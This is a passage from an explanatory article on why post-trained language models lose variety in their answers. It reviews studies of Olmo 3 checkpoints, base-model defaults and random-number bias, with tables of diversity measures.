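| 20 tokens (a short joke) | 1.3 | 3.9 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 900 tokens (a short story) | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.6 |

At a γ of 1.03, the three jokes would have probabilities of 0.505, 0.298 and 0.197, almost the same as before. The HelpSteer result is therefore evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse. That depends on β and the scale of the rewards, which companies seldom publish. If raters respond to the average, short answers should collapse much more than long ones.

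### How far the theory reaches

All of these formulas describe a model trained to the optimum. Developers usually stop training well before that point, partly because further training starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Stopping early can leave the model's answers more varied than they would be at the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues' most realistic experiment suggests that the difference can be large. They trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 10,000 WildChat conversations using a reward model, then collected ten answers to each of NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts. The original model gave 4.01 distinct answers out of ten. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it gave 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, a similar algorithm. Both changes are well within the margin of error. The drop in average distance between embeddings was a little clearer, from 0.220 to about 0.193. The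 model had already been through post-training, so it may have lost most of its variety before the experiment began.

The theory also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward and no KL penalty. A perfectly fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of its training examples, so its answers are narrow only if those examples are. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models could be either less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the dataset.

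The theory's most testable prediction is that, when several answers are equally good, typicality bias should make the base model's most likely answer the chat model's default. "Time is a river" is a plausible example. In janus's early post, text-davinci-002 and its base model differed in which random number they gave most often. This isn't a clear counterexample, because text-davinci-002 had no RLHF and the formula therefore doesn't strictly apply. It mainly shows that a model can develop a strong default without RLHF, and that this default need not be the base model's most likely answer.

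The names in Olmo's stories are also hard to explain by sharpening. Mara is more common than Elara in the pre-training fiction. If the base model's own stories followed that pattern, sharpening would increase Mara's lead, but the finished model strongly favours Elara.

The fiction in the post-training data fits much better. Elara, Elias and Mara appear in it at a ratio of about 5 to 2.4 to 1. Raising these numbers to the power 2.7 gives 76 to 11 to 1, close to the 78 to 10.5 to 1 in Olmo's stories. This would be expected if fine-tuning taught the model the names and later training sharpened its preferences, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. But the power was chosen to fit one of the two ratios, so only the other tests it, and the match could be a coincidence. Any process that favours common names would produce a similar pattern.

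Neither comparison is conclusive, because a name's frequency in the data can differ from its probability after a particular prompt. Mara could be more common overall even if Elara was the name the base model was most likely to produce after "Write a story." To test the prediction, researchers need to give the same prompt to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the finished model, and compare the outputs.

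## At which stage of post-training variety is lost

Researchers can find out which training step narrows a model's answers by giving the same prompts to copies of the model saved after each step. In early studies, they rarely had all of these copies, so they compared whichever versions they could train or download.

### Comparisons before Olmo 3

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes an early controlled test using Meta's 7B LLaMA model. It compared a version fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts with the same version after further training with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning. There was no meaningful difference on a third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether sentences from two summaries contradict each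 other.

Because the comparison began with the fine-tuned model, it can't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries of each post became even less varied, though under the formula for the optimum a higher β should preserve more variety. They didn't find out why.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used pairs of 7B models to simulate groups of people, with tasks such as choosing the colour each person associated with "chalk." The models with preference training generally showed smaller differences between individuals than their partners without it. But nearly all the partners had already been through some fine-tuning, and the only base model was left out because it gave so many invalid answers, so this study, too, is mostly about the later stages. A workshop paper from the same year, *Attributing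 Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, examined each step and reported that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the variety of next-token predictions and of whole answers differently.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared a more complete series of models: the Llama 3.1 base model, versions from three points in the Tülu 3 training, and Meta's own chat version. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, and it spread its answers fairly evenly. Of the trained versions, Tülu's SFT version was the least uneven.

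One of their games shows the stages more clearly. The model chooses one of seven hiding places, and an opponent that can see its probabilities searches the most likely one. If a player chose at random, the opponent would find them 14% of the time.

| Version | Found, 8B model | Found, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33% | 25% |
| After SFT | 59% | 47% |
| After DPO | 75% | 65% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 67% |

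SFT did the most to make the model's choices predictable, followed by DPO, and reinforcement learning added little. But in rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent, DPO had the largest effect. So even within one family of models, the stage that reduces variety most can depend on the task.

### Thirteen copies of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this kind, using 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, maths, factual questions, instructions, contested topics and stories. For most tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed the Think models' reasoning text before comparing the answers.

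The table shows how much the average distance between embeddings changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance. The last two rows are averages over the four tasks closest to ordinary open-ended requests: stories, general instructions (Alpaca), real chat requests (WildBench) and contested topics (PRISM).

| Training line and tasks | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
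| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think, four open-ended tasks | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39% |
| Instruct, four open-ended tasks | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33% |

For open-ended requests like "Write a story," SFT is the stage that matters most in both the Think and Instruct lines. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the contrast in the first two rows, where almost all of Think's loss came at SFT but about a third of Instruct's came at DPO. That contrast almost disappears on the open-ended tasks. Instruct's heavy losses at DPO came mainly from news summaries, factual questions and some of the maths and code tasks. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts a program's output, Instruct lost 9 points at SFT and 63 at DPO.

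RLVR had little effect on average, but it had a large effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. Instruct lost 37 points on GSM8K at this stage, after DPO had restored 21.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. It would be a mistake to conclude that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models had hardly learned to write differently. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as one would expect if the training rewarded other skills. On general instructions, by contrast, the judge preferred the answers of RL-Zero-General, the version with the broadest rewards, 77% of the time, and the distance between its answers was about half the base model's. (The Vendi Score fell much less there, from 2.2 to 2.0.)

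The sampling settings don't explain the loss of variety either. The base model was slightly more varied at its recommended settings than in the main comparison, so the temperature used there, if anything, made the gap look smaller.

### What happens to the stories

The story prompts came from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and were more detailed than "Write a story." The table gives the story results for each version in each line. The effective number is the Vendi Score for 16 stories, and the last column shows how often the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred a version's story to the base model's.

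| Version | Effective number of stories | N-gram diversity | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

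Most of the loss in variety and most of the improvement in win rate came during SFT. DPO and RLVR then reduced variety a little more and added at most a few points to the win rate. The judge compared one story from each model at a time, so the win rate did not penalize a finished model for giving different users the same story.

The wording became much more varied as the plots became more alike. The base model's very low n-gram score may be partly due to stories that got stuck repeating themselves. If so, it is unclear how much of its variety was worth having.

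Like Kirk and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check for contradictions. A score above 1 means sentences from different answers contradict each other more than they agree. Stories scored 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for the finished Think model and 1.02 for Instruct. Two stories can therefore have similar subjects but disagree about what happens, for example if the hero's brother dies in one and survives in the other. But the method compares sentences by their position in the text, which is a crude way to compare plots.

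### Removing the reasoning text

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might itself make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply, so that it had to answer immediately.

| Task | Base | Finished Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
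| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |

The figures are average distances between embeddings. Removing the reasoning restored about an eighth of the lost variety for stories and almost none for maths.

Karouzos and colleagues report that variety didn't recover on any task, but in their own figures the Reddit summaries regained most of the variety they had lost. The summaries also became much worse. The judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, so much of the extra variety may come from bad summaries.

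For stories, the result makes it unlikely that reasoning before answering causes most of the narrowing. Instruct also answers without reasoning and is just as narrow. But Think was trained on examples that contained reasoning, and turning reasoning off afterwards can't show what the model would have been like if it had been trained on examples without it.

### Training data or training method

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the data matters more than the method, because the Think and Instruct lines use the same three methods in the same order but lose variety at different stages. The answers in Think's fine-tuning data came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. In their view, Think lost most of its variety at SFT because its examples were narrow, which left little for DPO to remove.

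The developers fine-tuned Instruct from Think's SFT version rather than from the base model. That version had already lost 62% of its variety, and they trained it again on the broader data. This seriously complicates the comparison, because Instruct's −38 at SFT is the combined result of both rounds. The second round restored 24 points on average.

That recovery is some evidence that the data matters, since the same method made the model less varied with one dataset and more varied with another. But the recovery is weakest where it would matter most for mode collapse.

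| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 |
| Maths (MATH-Algebra) | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Chat requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 |

The second round restored most of the lost variety on factual questions and algebra but only about an eighth of it on stories, and it made responses to chat requests even less varied. The broader dataset may have contained no greater variety of stories, or variety may be hard to restore once a model has lost it. There is no way to tell which without a version of Instruct trained directly from the base model.

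The two lines differ in other ways besides the number of models that wrote their examples. Instruct's data left out the reasoning and added examples of calling external tools, and its DPO stage included extra conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. All the copies come from one institute and one 7B base model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The data explanation also doesn't easily account for the finished models. Think and Instruct were trained differently, yet their stories ended up with almost the same variety, at 0.199 and 0.202. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level, and suggest that raising that level would require a change of method. They may be right, but the similar final levels don't prove it, because the two models shared too much of their training. Both went through Think's SFT stage, used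 DPO prompts from the same pool and finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more informative experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varying only the data. They studied opinions rather than stories, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on dilemmas they had held back.

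With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new dilemmas well before they had finished one pass through the training data. The preference carried over to topics absent from training and to answers the models wrote in their own words, even where the base model had favored the other side. DPO, tested on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF, tested on Llama 3.1, produced the same kind of shift.

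One-sided data can therefore create a strong default under any of the three methods, even without preference training. This supports the emphasis on data, but every training example in this study favoured the same answer, whereas Olmo's fine-tuning set contains tens of thousands of different stories. Dierking and colleagues also recorded which side each model favoured across many dilemmas, but did not measure how much a model's answers varied when it was given the same dilemma repeatedly.

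For stories, one could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of the same base model on the same prompts, using answers from one language model for the first copy, from ten models for the second, and from many people for the third. If the example answers cause the loss of variety, the copies should differ in variety before any DPO training. Giving them all the same DPO training would then show whether they converge anyway.

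Preference training could still be partly responsible for a large loss of variety at SFT, because the models that wrote Olmo's examples had already been through post-training of their own. If preference training had narrowed their stories towards a few favourites, Olmo would pick up those favourites during SFT, before its own preference training began. The Olmo copies show when Olmo lost its variety, but it is hard to tell from them how much of the loss came from SFT as a method and how much from the data.

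### How much of the lost variety was bad answers

A base model makes many mistakes, and there are more ways to get an answer wrong than right. Some of the variety that post-training removes may therefore be variety among wrong answers. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks that a program can grade and measured the distance between only the correct answers.

The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in variety among correct answers by the drop among all answers. If Instruct had lost variety only because it stopped making mistakes, this ratio would be close to zero.

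| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with set formats (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
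| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares for some tasks, such as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but they agree about the extremes. On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety came from programs that didn't work. On IFEval, where many different texts can meet the same instructions, most of the loss was among correct answers.

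These shares are approximate because the distance between correct answers can be measured only on problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. For the base model, those are probably the easier problems, which may allow less variety than the harder ones that only Instruct could solve. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model succeeded on just 1.6% of first attempts.

The same calculation is impossible for creative writing because no program can mark a story as correct. Shypula and colleagues instead used their score, which combines variety and quality, to compare versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 before and after different kinds of post-training. Preference-trained models were 2.4 standard deviations less varied than SFT models when only the differences between outputs counted, but scored 1.5 standard deviations higher when quality was included.

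Because the score counts the quality of both stories in each pair, a rise in quality can offset a large loss of variety. The score stays the same if the difference between a model's stories falls from 0.54 to 0.20, as the embedding distance did for Olmo, while the quality of every story rises from 0.50 to 0.82.

Shypula and colleagues compared good answers on their own only for code. They gave the models 108 loosely described programming tasks and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something. Among valid programs, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models, but they did better overall because many more of their programs ran.

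The overall comparison for code is flawed, though, because the pairwise formula that Shypula and colleagues adopted counts a working program and a broken one as two different answers. If a model writes 32 programs, eight of them working but identical and the other 24 broken, it scores 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it has produced only one distinct working program. Part of the apparent gain in useful variety could therefore come from having more working programs to pair with broken ones.

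Other evidence shows that post-training can remove variety among good answers. Every integer from 0 to 10 is an equally acceptable random number, and West and Potts discarded replies that didn't follow the instructions. So the removal of bad answers can't explain the concentration on 7.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to improve quality without further training. The fine-tuned model wrote 16 summaries of each post, and they used the reward model to pick the best. GPT-4 rated these summaries above the RLHF model's. Across different posts, they were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's ordinary summaries, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. Choosing answers with a reward model therefore doesn't have to make them more alike across prompts. The comparison used only one summary per post, so it doesn't show whether the chosen summaries of a single post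 would also stay varied.

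## Whether the defaults are already in the base model

Comparing checkpoints can show that SFT removes much of a model's variety, but not whether it creates the favourite answers or brings out ones the base model already had. Fortier and colleagues tried to find out which happens by comparing checkpoints, changing the fine-tuning data and prompting base models directly. They conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies defaults learned in pre-training.

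### Similarity after each stage

The team first gave 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat to two OLMo 3 models and two Tülu 3 models, testing the checkpoints saved after each of three training stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR). They collected 50 answers per request at each stage and averaged the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
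| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

OLMo's answers were already very similar after SFT. Tülu gives weaker evidence that the similarity predates DPO. Its scores after SFT were close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and DPO then added about 0.09. On some requests, though, the favourite answer was clearly there from the start. In the paper's sample answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, all four models compared time to a river at all three stages.

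Later training made answers more alike, but the requests that drew the most uniform answers after SFT still drew the most uniform ones. The rank correlation from one stage to the next was between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Some of this stability may come from the requests themselves, since some leave less room for variety than others. The comparison doesn't cover the base models, which Fortier and colleagues left out because they need different prompts.

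### Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples

Next, the team fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small collection of requests and good answers. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]," none about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

When asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the fine-tuned model favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while its answers for hope were more varied. Training on the form "Like [image], [topic] is" instead produced similar but weaker preferences. None of the fine-tuning examples linked time to rivers, so the model must have learned that link in pre-training.

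The format alone may not have made the preferences so strong. Claude wrote the 30 added metaphors, so the model may have picked up a chatbot's style from them as well as the format.

In separate training runs, the team then added one metaphor for each test topic. When the team added the model's existing favourite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image, such as a thief for time, appeared in only 1% to 12% when added instead. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

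These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Training the whole network gave much the same result. The table shows how often the model used its most common image for each topic.

| Topic and favourite | No metaphor on the topic | One example of the favourite | One food metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
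| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |

After training on the food images, the model never used them in its answers, but every favourite became less common. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more varied fine-tuning data might not directly solve the problem. Their results give more reason for optimism, because one odd example per topic seems to have weakened the favourites without replacing them.

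Their claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a default also depends on the amount of data. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Those copies made up well under 1% of the training examples, although each one answered exactly the request that the team later used as a test. The model also saw every example 14 times during training, so even "one example" meant repeated exposure.

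Fortier and colleagues argue that one copy is a strong test because models converge on many answers that never occur in their post-training data. But Olmo 3's fine-tuning data does contain lighthouse stories, so repetition could have introduced that default even if the base model had no preference for it. Dierking and colleagues also showed, in an experiment with cultural dilemmas, that consistently one-sided examples can reverse a base model's preference.

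### Prompting base models directly

The third experiment used three base models without fine-tuning. The team had them complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time: time is," and similar sentences for the other topics. The completions varied widely, comparing time to things like a rubber band or a worm. One Llama completion described nostalgia as "a form of schizophrenia", and another as the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen.

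The team then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence. The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared in 100 answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
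| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Time is again an extreme case. For most other topics, the most common metaphor made up less than half of the answers. The models' metaphors for hope are more alike than the table shows, though, because they include related images such as a candle and a lighthouse.

The contrast with plain completion is real but hard to measure exactly. Without the opening phrase, many answers did not follow the "[topic] is a [image]" form, so the extraction program could not reliably identify their images. The answers' embeddings, which don't depend on that program, were also most similar to one another when the assistant-style opening was used.

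Base models also converged when nothing in the prompt suggested an assistant. In another version, the sentence followed a list of three metaphors, and the results depended heavily on how familiar those metaphors were.

| Examples in the prompt | Time as a river | Time as a thief | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three familiar metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Three less familiar metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |
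| One familiar, one less familiar, one odd | 64% | 15% | 21% |

A model that predicts text well should follow familiar metaphors with another familiar one. The opening "Sure! Happy to help." may likewise signal that conventional text will follow. The experiment would need other openings of similar length, such as a bored teenager's or a literary critic's, to separate the effect of an assistant's voice from that of conventional writing.

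### Why a short phrase can narrow a varied model

A base model has learned from many kinds of writers, and its prediction is in effect an average over the kinds that could have written the text so far. If k stands for a kind of writer, then

P(answer | text) = Σₖ P(k | text) × P(answer | k, text)

An average over different kinds of writers can be varied even if one kind nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose assistant-like writers compare time to a river in 90% of cases and other writers do so in 10%. If the model assigns a 10% probability to an assistant-like writer after a neutral opening, the overall probability of the river comparison is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

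Suppose that an assistant-like writer is 200 times as likely as anyone else to begin with "Sure! Happy to help." By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is assistant-like rises from 10% to about 96%, and the river's probability rises to 87%. These numbers are invented to roughly match Llama's result, but they show how a few words can make a model's answers much narrower without changing the model.

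Post-training could do something similar permanently, by making the model expect an assistant in every conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. Before developers routinely fine-tuned models for this role, they could get a rough assistant from a base model by giving it a transcript of helpful conversations to continue.

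Two studies of models' internal activity give this account some support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in chat models' activity that corresponds to acting as the assistant. Steering two base models along the same direction tended to make them write as helpful human characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for traits such as sycophancy form early in pre-training and still influence the model after post-training. Both papers concern character traits, so they make it more plausible that base models already contain an assistant character, but they don't show that this character already defaults to a particular metaphor or story.

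The format of a conversation can also bring out trained behaviour. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied how small OLMo 2 and Pythia models describe themselves. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is, the fine-tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the base model did. Removing the markers had a larger effect than any rewording of the question. This result fits janus's early observation that text-davinci-002 gave more evenly spread random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter.

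### Favourites that change during training

If post-training only amplified the base model's preferences, the favourite answer should stay the same, but for Llama it did so on only two of the five topics. The base model with the assistant-style opening and the version fine-tuned on LIMA both favoured a river for time and a shadow for doubt. Fine-tuning changed the favourite for language from a bridge to a map, for nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph, and for hope from a light to a compass. OLMo's base model mostly called time a thief, while the sample answers from its later versions all call it a river.

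Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several sets of preferences, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones. When they used examples about nature, for instance, the base models' images shifted towards seeds, mist and fog. The explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the claim about latent defaults. If a base model can favour many answers depending on the prompt, finding the final default among them doesn't explain why post-training brought out that one.

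Asking for a random number allows a more precise test because researchers can directly calculate the probability of each possible answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated these probabilities for 15 pairs of base and chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. In every pair, the chat model spread its choices across the numbers 1 to 30 less evenly than the base model, but the two models had the same most likely number in only three pairs. The table shows five of the 15 pairs.

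| Model | Base model's favourite | Chat model's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30 (6.5%) | 15 (99.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 (6.0%) | 17 (99.96%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19 (4.5%) | 17 (19.0%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 (17.8%) | 15 (99.3%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 17 (19.9%) | 17 (95.7%) |

An even spread would give each number 3.3%, so OLMo 2's base model barely favoured any number. Qwen3 1.7B is a stronger counterexample because its base model clearly preferred 17, yet post-training cut that number's probability to 0.04%. Sharpening the base model's distribution could not have done this, because sharpening raises every probability to the same power, which leaves their order unchanged.

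Ansari also found that the chat models almost never chose 10 or 20, while the base models chose them about as often as other numbers between the endpoints. The favourites were more stable over shorter ranges, where most base and chat models preferred 3 when choosing from 1 to 5, and 7 when choosing from 1 to 10.

These results depend on how Ansari asked the base models, because he always used the same prompt with two worked examples. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) instead gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die, and started the reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally."

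The base models favoured different numbers after different openings. After SFT, all the openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one that the base model had already produced after one of the 100 openings. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the numbers that the base model's distribution had favoured after that opening. By the end, those numbers had 43% more probability than in the base model for OLMo 2, and 28% more for Tülu 3.

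This could reconcile the two sets of results, because the chat model's favourite answer might look new under one prompt but already exist in the base model under another. However, Samanta and colleagues chose the best match from 100 distributions after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers. With so many candidates, one might look similar by chance, and they don't report how closely the base model could match an unrelated distribution. They also couldn't find a match for open-ended tasks such as metaphors about time. West also co-wrote the study by Fortier and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

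### Single words and how common they are

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, offers some of the best evidence that base models already lean towards the usual answers. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree," allowing only one word, and found the most common answer to each. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". Parikh then took about six leading answers to each question and checked which one had the highest probability in several base models. The base models ranked the chat models' most common answer first for 56% to 68% of the questions, compared with 17% expected by chance.

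For OLMo 3.1 32B, that figure stayed at 68% after SFT, but the favourite's average share of the probability on the leading answers rose from 44% to 58%. SFT strengthened this model's existing preferences without moving its ranking closer to the other models' favourites. The test compares probabilities, so it doesn't depend on base models answering the question, which they often fail to do.

The famous default "serendipity" is an exception. The 105 models chose it 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word," but OLMo's 32B base model never chose it in 199 attempts. It was the fine-tuned version's most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%, so later training doesn't always strengthen a default that appears at SFT. The base model might still have chosen the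 word after an assistant-like opening, but Parikh did not test this.

Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that a metaphor's frequency in training text does not by itself predict whether it becomes a favourite with models. Parikh found the same for single words. Only 14 of the 96 favourites were the most common in English among the answers that models gave. For example, "potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers when models had to name a vegetable.

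This doesn't rule out pre-training as the source, since a word can be common overall without being the usual answer to a particular request. People mention potatoes in recipes and shopping lists, but may still choose a carrot as an example of a vegetable. To test this, researchers would have to count what follows similar requests in the training data, which is much harder than counting words.

### Chatbot text in the pre-training data

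The term "base model" can also be misleading, because the model's training data may already contain a chatbot's answers. *Olmo 3* lists the contents of the 100-billion-token mix that finishes the base model's main training. About 1.1% of it is Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, and another 5% is Flan, an older collection of instructions and answers. Several more percent is reasoning written by other models, including Qwen's QwQ and Google's Gemini.

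OLMo's base model was therefore trained on well over a million examples of how an assistant should answer. If its answers narrow after "Sure! Happy to help.", it may be imitating chatbots whose own post-training had narrowed their answers. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other two models to converge. Meta has not published Llama 3.1's training data, so outside researchers can't rule this out for Llama either.

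A default in today's base models could come from human writing, from the prediction objective or from text written by earlier chatbots. Prompting the finished base model cannot separate these sources, so finding a default there is not enough to show that convergence arises naturally from learning to predict text.

Pythia would make a cleaner test because, according to Šekrst, its developers trained it on text collected before chatbot transcripts became widespread. If Pythia also defaulted to a river after an assistant-like opening, the default could not depend on copying chatbots. Researchers could use the same opening to generate several thousand stories with Pythia and OLMo's base model. If lighthouse keepers named Elias appeared in OLMo's stories but not in Pythia's, that would suggest they came from chatbot text, although the models also differ in size and age.

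### Defaults that post-training does add

Some of an assistant's habits come more clearly from post-training. Šekrst traced chatbots' standard denial of being conscious and found that it was almost absent from the pre-training data but common in the much smaller set of fine-tuning conversations. SFT made the models routinely refer to themselves as AI, and preference optimisation then suppressed other claims about themselves. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the case shows that enough consistent examples can establish an answer that was rare in pre-training.

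Another example concerns a coin toss that decides whether an assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model treated the coin as fair, while the finished model gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task. In OLMo 3, this bias first appeared at DPO in the Instruct line and never appeared in the Think line. Pre-training may supply the idea of a harmless assistant, but whether that idea affects predictions about the coin seems to depend on later training.

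## What a more specific prompt changes

An obvious way to avoid another lighthouse keeper is to ask for something more specific. The added detail can replace one default answer with another, or it can widen the range of answers the model gives.

### What a prompt leaves open

A prompt for a story can be as vague as "Write a story", can name a setting, as in "Write a story set in a shipyard", or can be a full brief, such as one for a story set in a Glasgow shipyard in 1971, in which Moira, a crane driver, finds an error in the plans an hour before a launch and tells nobody.

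| Choice | "Write a story" | "…set in a shipyard" | Full brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Default | Shipyard | Glasgow shipyard, 1971 |
| Name | Default | Default | Moira |
| Job | Default | Default for a shipyard | Crane driver |
| Central event | Default | Default | A hidden error |
| Other characters | Default | Default | Default |
| Ending | Default | Default | Default |

Asking for a story set in a shipyard rules out the lighthouse, but the model can still write about Elias. If it always writes about Elias, an old welder finishing his last ship, it is just as repetitive as before. With the full brief, every story features Moira because the user asked for her, so her name isn't a sign of mode collapse. The model can still repeat itself in whatever the brief leaves open. In Matthews and Hamilton's study, for example, the poems shared words even when the prompt set both form and subject.

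Repeating one brief is also different from using many briefs. If each request comes from a pool of briefs, the entropy of the stories has two parts:

H(story) = H(story | brief) + I(story; brief)

H(story | brief) is the average variety in the stories when someone repeats the same brief. The mutual information, I(story; brief), is the variety that comes from differences between briefs. Suppose each of 20 briefs leads to two equally likely stories, and no two briefs share a story. Together the briefs produce 40 stories, but a user who keeps repeating one brief sees only two.

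### A new stock heroine

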